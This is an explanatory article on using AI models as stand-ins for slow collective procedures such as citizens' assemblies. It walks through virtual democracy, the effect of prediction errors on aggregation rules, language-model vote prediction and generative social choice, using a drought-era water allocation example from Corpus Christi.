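# Predicting a Group's Decision: AI Models as Stand-ins for Slow Collective Choice

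## Why an AI acting for a group has to predict the group's decision

A collective procedure is a fixed way for a group to reach a decision, such as a referendum, a committee vote or a citizens' assembly. These procedures take time because people have to understand the question, argue about it and vote. Software that acts on a group's behalf often can't wait that long. It makes many choices between its overseers' meetings, including some they would have wanted to make themselves. One response is to train a model to estimate what the procedure would decide, and to let the software act on that estimate, called a predicted verdict. The decision the group itself reaches is an actual verdict, and a model whose output is used in place of an actual verdict is a stand-in.

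Suppose an AI system controls the water pumps and valves of a city in a long drought. It answers to a citizens' assembly of 100 residents, which meets four times a year. At 2 a.m. one August night, a pumping station fails. The system has a few minutes to reduce demand before pressure drops across the whole network, and it can close the valves to the industrial district first or to the residential districts first. The assembly has never discussed this choice and won't meet for another seven weeks, which is about the average wait when meetings are thirteen weeks apart.

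Corpus Christi, a petrochemical centre in Texas, faced a slower version of the invented city's question in 2026. Its utility supplies about 500,000 residents, but more than half of the water goes to industry, including refineries and chemical plants, according to Inside Climate News' *Corpus Christi Plans to Declare a ‘Water Emergency.’ What Does That Mean?* On 28 April the city council unanimously postponed a vote on who would have to cut back and by how much, because members wanted to know more about enforcement (The Texas Tribune, 2026). On 12 May the council voted seven to two to give initial approval to a plan based on 25 per cent cuts, but it had moved the final vote from 19 May to 2 June (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

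Residents who wanted industry to pay more petitioned for a ballot measure instead. By mid-June they had submitted over 12,000 signatures (Bishop, 2026, *Fair Water Amendment petitioners submit over 12,000 signatures*). Their measure would end industry's exemption from drought surcharges and charge large users more during shortages (Rackley, 2026, *Citizen petition puts industrial water surcharges before Corpus Christi voters*). It reached the ballot on 3 November, twenty weeks after the petition. Voters approved it, but it will have no effect for at least five years (Baddour, Salazar and Cihak, 2026, *Corpus Christi Approves Water Charges for Industrial Giants*).

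### How long real procedures take

The assembly in the example is a mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen by lot to study a question, discuss it and recommend a decision. Organisers commonly post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to randomly chosen people, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the group resembles the wider public. Members hear and question experts and interested parties, weigh the options with trained facilitators and vote on recommendations. This account comes from Česnulaitytė's chapter *Models of representative deliberative processes*, in a 2020 study of 289 cases from 1986 to 2019 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Key trends*, a companion chapter also by Česnulaitytė, adds average costs where organisers had disclosed them.

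| Procedure | People | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | €1.82 million |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | €66,600 |
| Citizens' council | 15 | 1.7 | 1 week | €13,000 |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | consecutive days | no data |

The averages for citizens' assemblies rest on only six cases, but later ones look similar. France's 2025 convention on how children's time is organised began with 140 people and met over seven weekends from June to November, according to *Session 3 de la Convention citoyenne sur les temps de l'enfant* (2025), a page by CESE, the advisory council that ran it. Its 133 members published their twenty proposals on 23 November, after 21 days of deliberation (Charbonnier, *Les temps de l'enfant*, 2025). City assemblies are smaller but still expensive. New America's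 *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) puts the cost of five weekends on a land-use dispute in Petaluma, California, at $450,000. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the city budgeted $150,000, and private money and donated staff time brought the total value close to half a million.

A deliberative poll is quicker. It surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss the question, usually over a weekend. It can still be expensive. According to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, an early national poll in the United States cost $3.5 million.

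No organiser could convene any of these between the time the pump fails and the time the pressure falls. Money does not solve the problem for less urgent choices either. Holding a citizens' jury every week would cost roughly €3.5 million a year at the OECD average cost, and each verdict would still arrive about five weeks after the question.

### Waiting, rules, delegates and defaults

Prediction has competitors, and a city would reasonably try them before it trusted a model.

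On the night of the pump failure, if the AI waits for the group to decide, pressure falls everywhere, and customers on high ground and at the far ends of the pipes lose their water first, an order nobody voted for either. Corpus Christi's council could postpone its vote in April because the emergency was still months away.

A group could write rules in advance, and Corpus Christi has many, including drought rules that software can apply without asking anyone. Under the City of Corpus Christi's *Drought Contingency Plan*, the combined level of two reservoirs triggers successive drought stages. All restrictions end once that level has stayed above 50 per cent for 15 consecutive days. Benitez (2026) reported in *Local water supply hits 40.2% capacity* that it stood at 40.2 per cent at the end of November. The City of Corpus Christi's *City Council Gives Final Approval of Level 1 Water Emergency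 Policies* (2026) sets out the rules for a declared emergency. Each customer's allocation is a baseline less 25 per cent, so a household with a baseline of 8,000 gallons a month gets 6,000. It pays a surcharge of $4 per 1,000 gallons above the allocation and $8 per 1,000 above the baseline.

The difficulty starts with cases the drafters did not foresee. The council left the baselines for apartment blocks and wholesale customers open to review until it had better data. Inside Climate News reported that city leaders meant to exempt hospitals, but that the water department's chief operating officer told the council only some uses, such as surgery, were easy to decide, and officials would judge others case by case. Suppose the assembly in the example once resolved that "essential services" should lose water last, and the industrial district contains the plant that makes the chlorine for the city's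 drinking water. The plant could count as industry or as an essential service. A strict reader could go by the ordinary meaning of the words and accept whatever follows. Most readers would ask what the assembly would have said if someone had mentioned the plant, which already requires an informal prediction.

A human delegate on call can assess an unusual situation and answer for the decision afterwards. In Corpus Christi, the city manager or a designee can declare a Level 1 Water Emergency on finding that the city is within 180 days of failing to meet demand, according to KRIS 6 News' *What happens under a Level 1 Water Emergency?*, and the council has authorised the same office to start the surcharges. Few arrangements work better than a delegate for a single decision of that size when there are days to make it. But a control system that adjusts flows every few minutes raises more questions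 than a person on call can read.

The delegate also has to work out what the group wants, unless the group has handed over the decision outright. Even well-informed officials can get this wrong. In the spring of 2026, Corpus Christi's staff proposed cutting off water to households that exceeded their allotment for more than a month, and barring car washes from using city water. The mayor immediately objected to the shut-offs. Under the ordinance the council finally passed, households that use too much water face a surcharge but no other enforcement action, and commercial car washes can keep using city water. The staff were proposing rules rather than forecasting a vote, but an official who relied on their draft in early May to judge the council's wishes would have cut off households that the council decided a month later not to cut off.

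The remaining option is a safe default, a preset action for cases that nobody has settled. Engineers prefer defaults that do little damage and are easy to reverse, which is sound practice for a jammed valve or a faulty sensor but works less well when every available action takes water from somebody. Even an equal percentage cut would not be neutral, because about 70 per cent of homes in Corpus Christi already used less than the planned restrictions would allow. City officials hoped to save 15.7 million gallons a day and expected 0.0 million of that from residents, so practically the whole reduction would fall on large industrial users. One Exxon plastics plant uses 13 million gallons a day. Cutting industry first would protect household water use at some risk to jobs, and cutting households first would do the reverse.

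A default that ignores everyone's wishes can still pass a formal test of equal treatment. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, a procedure is anonymous if it treats all voters alike. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that an AI system can meet this requirement by ignoring everyone.

A sensible city would use all four devices, and they would be enough on most nights. On the other nights, the system acts on an assumption about what the assembly would want, whether its engineers built that assumption into an explicit model or left it implicit in a default setting.

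### Decided already, decided now, decided under better conditions

"What does the assembly want?" can mean three things, and a predictor built for one of them may give a wrong answer to another.

The first question is what the assembly has already decided. Answering it means finding and interpreting minutes and resolutions, but the answer can be out of date. After the November vote in Corpus Christi, the city's emergency rules were still those the council had passed in June, while the ballot had just supplied fresh evidence that voters wanted large industrial users to pay more. An official bound by existing decisions had to apply the June rules, but one asked to predict the next referendum on water should have given the ballot more weight. Anyone making a prediction also has to specify which procedure they are predicting, since a council and an electorate can both speak for the same city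 and disagree.

The second is what the assembly would decide if someone put the question to it now, with its actual members, their current views and its normal procedure. For the pump failure, this is how the 100 residents would vote if they could meet before the pressure fell and hear the usual kind of briefing. Nobody can look up the answer, but in other cases the city can test such predictions by asking the assembly.

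The third is what the assembly would decide under better conditions, such as more information, more time or less prejudice. Replacing what people think with what they would think under those conditions is called idealization. Deliberative polls were designed to measure something of this kind. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the changes of opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if people could become more informed and engaged. The changes can be large enough to reverse a majority. In a 2010 poll in Britain, support for holding a referendum on leaving the European Union fell from 60 to 45 per cent during the event, and support for lowering the voting age to 16 rose from 40 to 51 per cent. In South Korea in 2011, the share of participants who wanted the country to have nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 per cent.

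Two accurate models, one predicting the first survey and the other predicting the second, would have given opposite answers on all three items. Some organisers also put the same questions to people who do not take part, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the week's news. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues used such a control group in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, when they brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss five national issues.

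A group's decision procedure determines whether a prediction describes the group as it is now or an improved version of it. If an electorate decides by ballot, the opinion it would hold after a weekend of briefings is an idealization, because it has not formed that view and may never form it. A citizens' assembly ordinarily holds briefings and discussion before it decides, so a prediction of what it would decide now has to include their effect. A phone poll of its members without that preparation would leave the effect out.

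### Predicting the result or predicting the members

There are two ways to build the predictor. One is to train a model on past questions and the assembly's verdicts on them, then have it estimate the verdict on a new question directly. The other is to predict how each member would vote and then count the predicted votes.

Counting requires an aggregation rule, which turns many people's votes, rankings or ratings into one result. Social choice theorists treat such a rule as a function from the voters' preferences to one of the available options. Bachmann and colleagues similarly describe an AI system that serves several people as a function, *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*, where *X* is the situation, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the *n* people's stated preferences, and *Y* is what the system does. In the drought, *X* is the failed pump and *Y* is a valve setting. The stated preferences need not mention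 failed pumps. A member might leave a page of plain text or a set of choices between pairs of cases, from which a trained model predicts which of two outcomes that member would prefer tonight.

The choice of rule can settle the outcome even when every vote is known. Suppose that the assembly has a third option, to cut both groups equally, and that its 100 members rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
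|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Industry first | Equal cuts | Households first |
| 35 | Households first | Equal cuts | Industry first |
| 25 | Equal cuts | Households first | Industry first |

If the option with the most first choices wins, industry loses its water first, with 40 votes. If the top two options go to a run-off, the 25 members whose favourite was eliminated switch to "households first", which wins 60 to 40. If the winner has to beat each of the other options head-to-head, the group chooses equal cuts, which beats "industry first" 60 to 40 and "households first" 65 to 35.

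A model that predicts the group's verdicts directly learns whichever rule produced the verdicts in its training data, along with everything else that shaped them, including the discussion. But it has few verdicts to learn from. An assembly that meets four times a year and settles five questions each time produces twenty verdicts a year, whereas 100 members who each compare thirty pairs of cases produce 3,000 judgments in an afternoon. Predicting each member separately also shows how the assembly would split, and if the assembly switches from a simple count to a run-off, the builder only has to change the counting step. This method leaves out what members would say to one another before voting unless the builder models that too, as the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike has proposed.

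## Predicting each person's vote and counting the predictions

Most early systems left out the discussion. Their builders collected people's choices in advance, fitted a model to each person's choices, and counted the models' predictions as votes in each new case. This method is called virtual democracy, and later systems adapted the version in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017).

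In the drought example, each assembly member would first compare pairs of imagined emergencies, such as cutting off 3,000 homes for two hours or shutting a refinery for a day. The software describes each option as a list of numbers, *x*, which might be homes without water, hours of interruption and jobs affected. The builder uses a member's answers to estimate a list of weights, β, one for how much each feature matters to that member. The member's score for an option, β·*x*, is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights. On the night the pump fails, the software scores the available options for all 100 members, turns each member's scores into a ranking and applies the assembly's aggregation rule.

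People don't always answer such questions consistently, so the model includes some randomness. In Noothigattu and colleagues' version, the probability that a person prefers option *x* to option *z* is Φ(β·(*x* − *z*)), where β is the person's weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50 per cent when the two options have equal scores, 84 per cent when *x* leads by one point and 98 per cent when it leads by two. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's recorded choices most likely.

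### 1.3 million voters and one formula

The choices came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. Each dilemma offered two outcomes that killed different groups of characters, and a session had 13 dilemmas. The data recorded 23 features of each outcome, including counts of 20 character types such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 comparisons, an average of about 14 each.

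Fourteen answers are very few for estimating 23 weights, and Noothigattu and colleagues conceded that the resulting models of individuals might not be accurate. They also ran simulations with invented voters whose true preferences they knew. The fitted models picked the right winner among five options 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent of the time with 100.

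A car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million models. The team therefore averaged everyone's weights into a single list beforehand, and the car picks the option that scores highest under those weights. A theorem about a relation called swap dominance justifies using this average instead of holding a vote. Option A swap-dominates option B if swapping the two in a ranking that places A above B never produces a more common ranking. With three options, this means that A-B-C is at least as common as B-A-C, A-C-B at least as common as B-C-A, and C-A-B at least as common as C-B-A.

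A voting rule is swap-dominance efficient if it never elects an option without also electing every option that swap-dominates it. Nearly every familiar rule meets this condition, because any rule does if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in somebody's ranking. In a population that follows the single averaged model, the option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others, so all these rules put it first or tied for first. The builder therefore doesn't have to choose among them, and the car needs only one short calculation per option.

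The theorem does not establish whether the averaged model describes the actual voters. No averaged model of this kind could reproduce the rankings in the drought assembly, where three rules produced three different winners. More members held the ranking "industry, equal, households" than its reverse, but 25 members held "equal, households, industry" and nobody held "equal, industry, households", so neither industry nor households swap-dominates the other. Averaging makes the choice of rule irrelevant by removing the disagreements among members that led the rules to different winners.

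Noothigattu and colleagues tested the effect of averaging on 3,000 test cases by comparing the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over the individual models. (With *m* options, each voter gives *m* − 1 points to their first choice, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero.) The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. But both were predictions, and nobody knew how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted on the test cases, so the experiment could not show how often the system would have matched them.

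### Twenty-three voters at a food charity

A builder with fewer voters and more time can skip the averaging. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers each handled over 100 donations on a busy day, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, published in 2019, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building models of 23 voters drawn from the charity's staff, recipients, volunteers and donors.

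Participants first made 40 to 50 comparisons between possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and several other factors. Many also wrote a scoring rule by hand. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched between 56 and 94 per cent of each person's choices, averaging about 83 per cent across the 14 people tested. For the volunteer whose learned model matched only 56 per cent, the handwritten rule matched 80 per cent. Of the 15 people who saw both kinds of model, ten chose the learned one to represent them and five chose their own rule.

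The participants also decided how much each group should count. On average they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipients, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. With three staff members and six donors, each staff member's model had about 15 per cent of the vote and each donor's had about 2 per cent.

For each donation, the system combined the models' rankings by Borda count and showed the top twelve organisations to a dispatcher, who made the final choice, so the system's output was only advice. Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 past donations as if the algorithm's first choice had always received the food. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42. The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and the food went to poorer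 areas. These are good results for the charity, but the 23 participants never voted on those donations, so the replay cannot show whether the models predicted their choices correctly.

Researchers often list kidney exchange as another application, although its best-known version has no individual models and no vote. In these exchanges, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, asked 289 people to judge all 28 pairings of eight invented patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and whether they had skin cancer in remission. They pooled the answers to estimate one score *p* for each type of patient, so that the chance of a respondent choosing type *i* over type *j* is *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The algorithm used the scores only to break ties between solutions with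 the maximum number of transplants.

In simulations, the standard and adapted algorithms each matched about 62 per cent of pairs, but the adapted one matched the most favoured type (aged 30, light drinker, otherwise healthy) nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using such scores as values. If 90 per cent of people would save the younger patient, saving that patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much. The objection is sound, but the matches hardly changed when Freedman and colleagues substituted evenly spaced scores in the same order.

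### How errors pass through a count

All predictors get some votes wrong. Suppose 52 per cent of voters favour one side of a yes-or-no question and 48 per cent the other, and a model predicts each vote correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the rest. The majority's expected share of the predicted vote is 0.52 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.508, so the expected margin shrinks from 4 points to 1.6. In general, an accuracy of *a* multiplies the margin by 2*a* − 1, which is 0.4 here.

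The larger side is still ahead, but by so little that chance can reverse the result. With 1,001 voters, the predicted share typically varies by about 1.4 points either way, and the majority is only 0.8 points above half. The majority wins about 71 per cent of the time. More voters make a reversal less likely, because independent errors increasingly cancel out.

If the accuracy is instead 68 per cent for the majority's supporters and 72 per cent for the minority's, overall accuracy is practically the same, at 69.9 per cent. But the majority's expected share of the predicted votes is now 0.52 × 0.68 + 0.48 × 0.28 = 0.488, so the count is more likely to favour the minority, and adding voters makes this wrong result more certain.

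| Voters | Right side wins, 70% accuracy for both | Right side wins, 68% for majority and 72% for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (a coin settles ties) | 57% | 40% |
| 1,001 | 71% | 20% |
| 10,001 | 96% | 0.4% |

A builder who knew both accuracies could work backwards from 48.8 per cent to the true 52, but a small error in the accuracies can spoil the correction. If the builder believed that accuracy for the minority was 70 per cent instead of 72, the corrected figure would be 49.5 per cent, and the predicted winner would still be wrong.

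A model can also be wrong about all the voters at once. Suppose it predicts every vote correctly on seven nights out of ten and gets every vote wrong on the other three, perhaps because its input omitted the fact that the industrial district makes the city's chlorine. Its predictions of individual votes are still 70 per cent accurate, but its predictions of the verdict are no more accurate than that, whether there are 100 voters or a million. A reported accuracy of 70 per cent could describe any of these three cases, so a city would need to know how accuracy differs between the two sides and whether the errors tend to occur on the same nights.

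### Which counting rules tolerate errors

With three or more options, the aggregation rule can create its own uneven errors. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on the true ones. They used the Mallows model, which treats each predicted ranking as a random distortion of that voter's true ranking. Every additional pair of options in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by φ, a number between 0 and 1. The closer φ is to 1, the noisier the predictions. Neighbouring options are more likely to change places than a voter's first and last choices.

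They proved that Borda count is robust to this kind of noise. If one option leads another by a large enough gap in average score, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, no reversals occurred for φ up to 0.3, and at higher noise levels reversals quickly became rarer as the gap widened.

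They also proved that a large family of rules lacks this robustness. Whenever the head-to-head majorities form a consistent order, these rules return that order. The family includes several methods that social choice theorists favour, such as Kemeny's, Copeland's and Schulze's. For every rule in the family, there are elections with large majorities in which prediction errors will probably reverse a pair of options, and adding voters does not help.

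A small example shows why. Suppose 100 voters rank five food pantries, with φ = 0.5. Sixty rank pantry A first and B second, and the other forty rank B first and A last. In a true head-to-head vote, A beats B by 60 to 40. The model gets the order of A and B right only two times in three for the sixty, who rank them next to each other, but 89 per cent of the time for the forty, who rank them at opposite ends. The expected predicted vote for A is about 60 × 0.667 + 40 × 0.105, or 44, so B wins the predicted vote. This is the 68-and-72 problem again, except that here the model is equally good for everyone, and its accuracy on A and B varies because of where the two pantries stand in people's rankings.

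B wins the Borda count both before and after the noise. It leads A by 340 points to 240 on the true rankings, and is expected to lead by about 282 to 223 on the predicted ones. If the real group settles such questions by head-to-head majority, a Borda count of its predicted votes will reliably get its decision wrong. The theorem is a good reason for a group without a voting rule to adopt Borda count, as the food charity did, but a weak reason to use it when predicting a group that votes in some other way. The theorem also doesn't help with the 52-to-48 question, because a Borda count with two options is an ordinary majority vote. Its proof assumes independent errors and equal noise for every voter.

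Borda count's stability may have a more general explanation. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectured that Borda count preserves the outcome better than any other fair rule when random errors corrupt the votes. The conjecture covers only rules that give no single voter much influence and never elect an option that would lose every head-to-head contest.

Automation creates another problem with majority rule because the same voters now decide far more cases. If 51 members of the drought assembly always vote alike, they will decide all of the next 100 valve settings, even if the other 49 members disagree every time. Assemblies often soften this by bargaining across issues, but counting predicted votes one case at a time leaves no room for bargaining. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024; revised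 March 2025) studies rules that share decisions out over time. Under these rules, a bloc of 49 members who always agree would get an outcome they approve of in at least 49 of the 100 cases. One such rule, Sequential Phragmén, can do this without knowing which cases will come up later. It counts each decision against the voters who approved of it, so frequent winners have less influence on the next one.

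Chandak and colleagues also used the Moral Machine data, training a separate model for each country and combining the models' votes. Their voting rules spread satisfaction more evenly across groups than a single model trained on everyone's answers did. These rules are fairer, but they are again the wrong ones for predicting what a city's assembly would decide under its ordinary majority rule.

### Language models as predictors of policy choices

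All these systems need options that can be described in numbers, which is awkward for policy proposals written in prose. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used language models that could read the proposals directly. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

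The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, together with a short description of each person that included details such as age, sex, education, location and political views. The models then predicted the other half's choices from such descriptions alone. LLaMA-2 7B was right 76.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B were right 69 to 70 per cent of the time. BERT, an older and smaller model, did no better than a coin toss.

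Party loyalty could explain much of this, since someone on the left will usually prefer Lula's proposals. The researchers therefore compared the models with a rule that always picked the proposal from the participant's own side. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65 to 77 per cent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which can't be predicted from party loyalty.

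The researchers measured a proposal's support by its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. Win rates from a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the full group's win rates. When a model trained on that sample added predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants, the figure rose to about 75 per cent. When the sample included a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points. Predictions that were wrong a quarter to a third of the time therefore still gave useful totals, particularly where there was little real data. These results concern the full group of 267 volunteers, not the Brazilian electorate.

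This way of scoring does not penalise errors that pull all the win rates towards 50 per cent by the same factor, as in the 52-to-48 example, because they leave the correlation with the true rates unchanged. Errors that differ between groups are more worrying. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without, even after the researchers trained them on equal numbers from each group. If conservatives were narrowly ahead on some proposal, a count of these predictions could easily put liberals in front. Gudiño and colleagues also found that some models' answers depended on which proposal came first, with consistency below 70 per cent in some cases.

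These models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones, so their accuracy does not show what is possible now. But greater accuracy alone would not remove the problem. A model that correctly identified 90 per cent of liberals and 86 per cent of conservatives would still predict a liberal majority when conservatives led 51 to 49.

### Putting a predicted winner to a real vote

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) went further than most studies by asking real people to vote on what the predicted voters had preferred. Groups of four played an online investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a redistribution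 rule divided it among them.

The researchers first trained neural networks on records of human games to create virtual players that contributed and voted roughly as people did. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to search for the redistribution rule that won the most votes from these players. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again. The chance of playing a rule again equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

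| Rival rule | Real votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule optimised on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63.3% |

In a simulated tournament decided by virtual votes, paying players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed beat all the other standard rules. This rule also came closest to the AI-designed rule when real people voted. It did best in the most unequal groups, where one player had 10 coins and the others had 2 or 4 each. The AI-designed rule took only 47.4 per cent of the vote in those groups, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

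The rule optimised on purely self-interested players shows how much depended on the human data. In unequal groups, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who were enough to form a majority. But the richest player soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and the poorer players lost money too. When all four players started with the same amount, the two optimised rules were about equally popular.

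Unlike predicting a vote on fixed options, searching for the most popular option risks selecting one that the virtual voters like only because the model is wrong about people. Koster and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly collecting new human games and votes and retraining the virtual players on them. They described the method as a way to design policies for people to consider, and said that it did not support a form of "AI government" in which software makes policy without human intervention.

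## Predicting reactions to proposals nobody has voted on

Virtual democracy counts predicted votes, so it requires a list of options. On the night of the pump failure, the software can compare "industry first", "households first" and "equal cuts" only if somebody has already written them down. The assembly might prefer something that isn't on the list, such as cutting industry first but sparing the plant that makes the city's chlorine. A language model can write new options and estimate how each member would react to them, using what that member has written on the subject.

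*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method in which a language model writes new proposals and predicts how each participant would rate them. Theorems guarantee how well the chosen set of proposals represents the group, provided the model answers two types of query correctly. Experiments are needed to measure how close a real model comes to doing so.

### Two queries and a greedy search

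The discriminative query takes a person *i* and a statement α, and returns the rating that *i* would give α, written *u*ᵢ(α). The generative query takes a set of people *S* and a number *r*, and returns the statement, out of all possible statements, that maximises the *r*-th highest rating among the people in *S*.

*r* determines how many people the statement has to please. If *r* is 1, one delighted person is enough. If *r* equals the size of *S*, the statement has to satisfy its least enthusiastic reader, which favours cautious wording that everyone can accept. With 100 people and *r* = 20, the query can return a statement that 20 of them rate highly, even if the other 80 detest it.

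Fish and colleagues used the queries to condense many people's opinions into a slate, a short list of *k* statements. With *n* participants, each statement should speak for *n*/*k* of them. The process is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available statement in each round and never revises an earlier choice:

1. Use the generative query to find the statement with the highest (*n*/*k*)-th rating among the people who don't yet have one.
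2. Use discriminative queries to find the *n*/*k* people who rate it highest, and assign them to it.
3. Set those people aside and repeat until the slate has *k* statements.

Suppose six assembly members need a slate of three statements, each representing two members. To keep the example small, only four statements are possible, and ratings run from 0 to 6.

| Member | A: industry first, with pay for idle workers | B: industry first, except the chlorine plant | C: households first, for two hours at most | D: households first, by rota |
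|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Elif | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Femi | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In the first round, the second-highest rating is 6 for A, 5 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D. The process therefore picks A and assigns Ana and Ben to it. B has the best second-highest rating among the four people left, so Carla and Dan get B. Elif and Femi get C.

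### What the guarantee promises

Fish and colleagues proved that this process always achieves a property they call balanced justified representation. A slate has the property if it is possible to assign every person *i* to a statement ω(*i*), with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group *S*, statement α and rating θ satisfy all three of these conditions:

- *S* contains at least *n*/*k* people.
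- *u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every person *i* in *S*.
- *u*ᵢ(ω(*i*)) < θ for every person *i* in *S*.

In other words, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement and all its members like the same statement to a certain degree, at least one of them must get a statement they like that much.

The slate A, B, C passes this test, but A, C, D fails because only two of the first four members can have A. The other two have to take C or D, which all four rate at 1 or lower, even though all four rate B at 4 or more. Those two people are a large enough group for this to violate the condition with θ = 4.

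Suppose 90 out of 100 people hold one view and ten hold another. Without the requirement of equal shares, a slate with one statement for the 90 and four for the ten would pass, because everyone would have a statement they liked.

To prove this, suppose a group of at least *n*/*k* people all rate some statement α at θ or higher, and consider the first round in which the process assigns one of them. The whole group was still available at the start of that round, so the generative query could have returned α. The statement it did return must therefore have an (*n*/*k*)-th highest rating of at least θ. The people assigned in that round are the ones who rate the returned statement highest, so all of them, including the group member, rate it at θ or higher.

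This promise is fairly weak for the other members of the group. Once one of 20 like-minded people has a good statement, the promise no longer covers the remaining 19, because they are too few. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger condition, under which no sufficiently large group could find a statement that all its members preferred to the ones they already had. They constructed a case with six people and six statements in which no slate of three meets this condition.

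The generative query also has to take in everyone's opinions at once, but a language model can read only a limited amount of text. Fish and colleagues proved that if each query covers at most an eighth of the participants, some cases require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of participants. These cases are contrived, with a vast number of statements, each appealing to one arbitrary set of people and nobody else. When opinions have more structure, queries about random samples of participants are enough. The necessary sample size grows with the fourth power of the number of statements but doesn't depend on the number of participants, so the method could in principle serve a whole country.

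### Five statements about abortion

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o in their experiment, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best. In August 2024 they recruited 100 US residents who matched the population by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election. Participants answered four open questions about abortion, summarised their position in three sentences and rated how well five example statements captured their view. The scale ran from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), with 3 meaning "well" and 5 meaning "excellently".

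To test the discriminative query, the researchers hid one of a participant's five ratings and had GPT-4o predict it from everything else the person had written. The average error across 500 predictions was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy was similar, at 83.3 per cent, when the two ratings came from different people rating the same statement, so the model was doing more than telling popular statements from unpopular ones.

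The generative query was harder. GPT-4o wrote good statements for a given group but was poor at identifying which 20 people could agree on something. The researchers therefore used a clustering algorithm to find like-minded groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and kept the draft with the best predicted ratings.

Three of the five final statements were nearly identical defences of legal abortion. One was in favour of making abortion illegal in most cases, and one was against it as a form of birth control but for allowing it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life. The repetition is deliberate, because a view that about 60 per cent of people hold should get three of the five statements.

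A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements in the slate. The researchers used these ratings to assign 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100 people, 54 said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally", 30 said "excellently", and only one gave a rating below "well".

These ratings are much stronger evidence than a predicted score because they come from real people whose opinions the model had never seen. But a simpler method did almost as well. When GPT-4o read all 100 original responses and wrote five statements in one go, 78 of the same 100 people rated their assigned statement "excellently" or "exceptionally", six fewer than with the more elaborate process. Most of the success therefore came from the language model's ability to summarise opinions.

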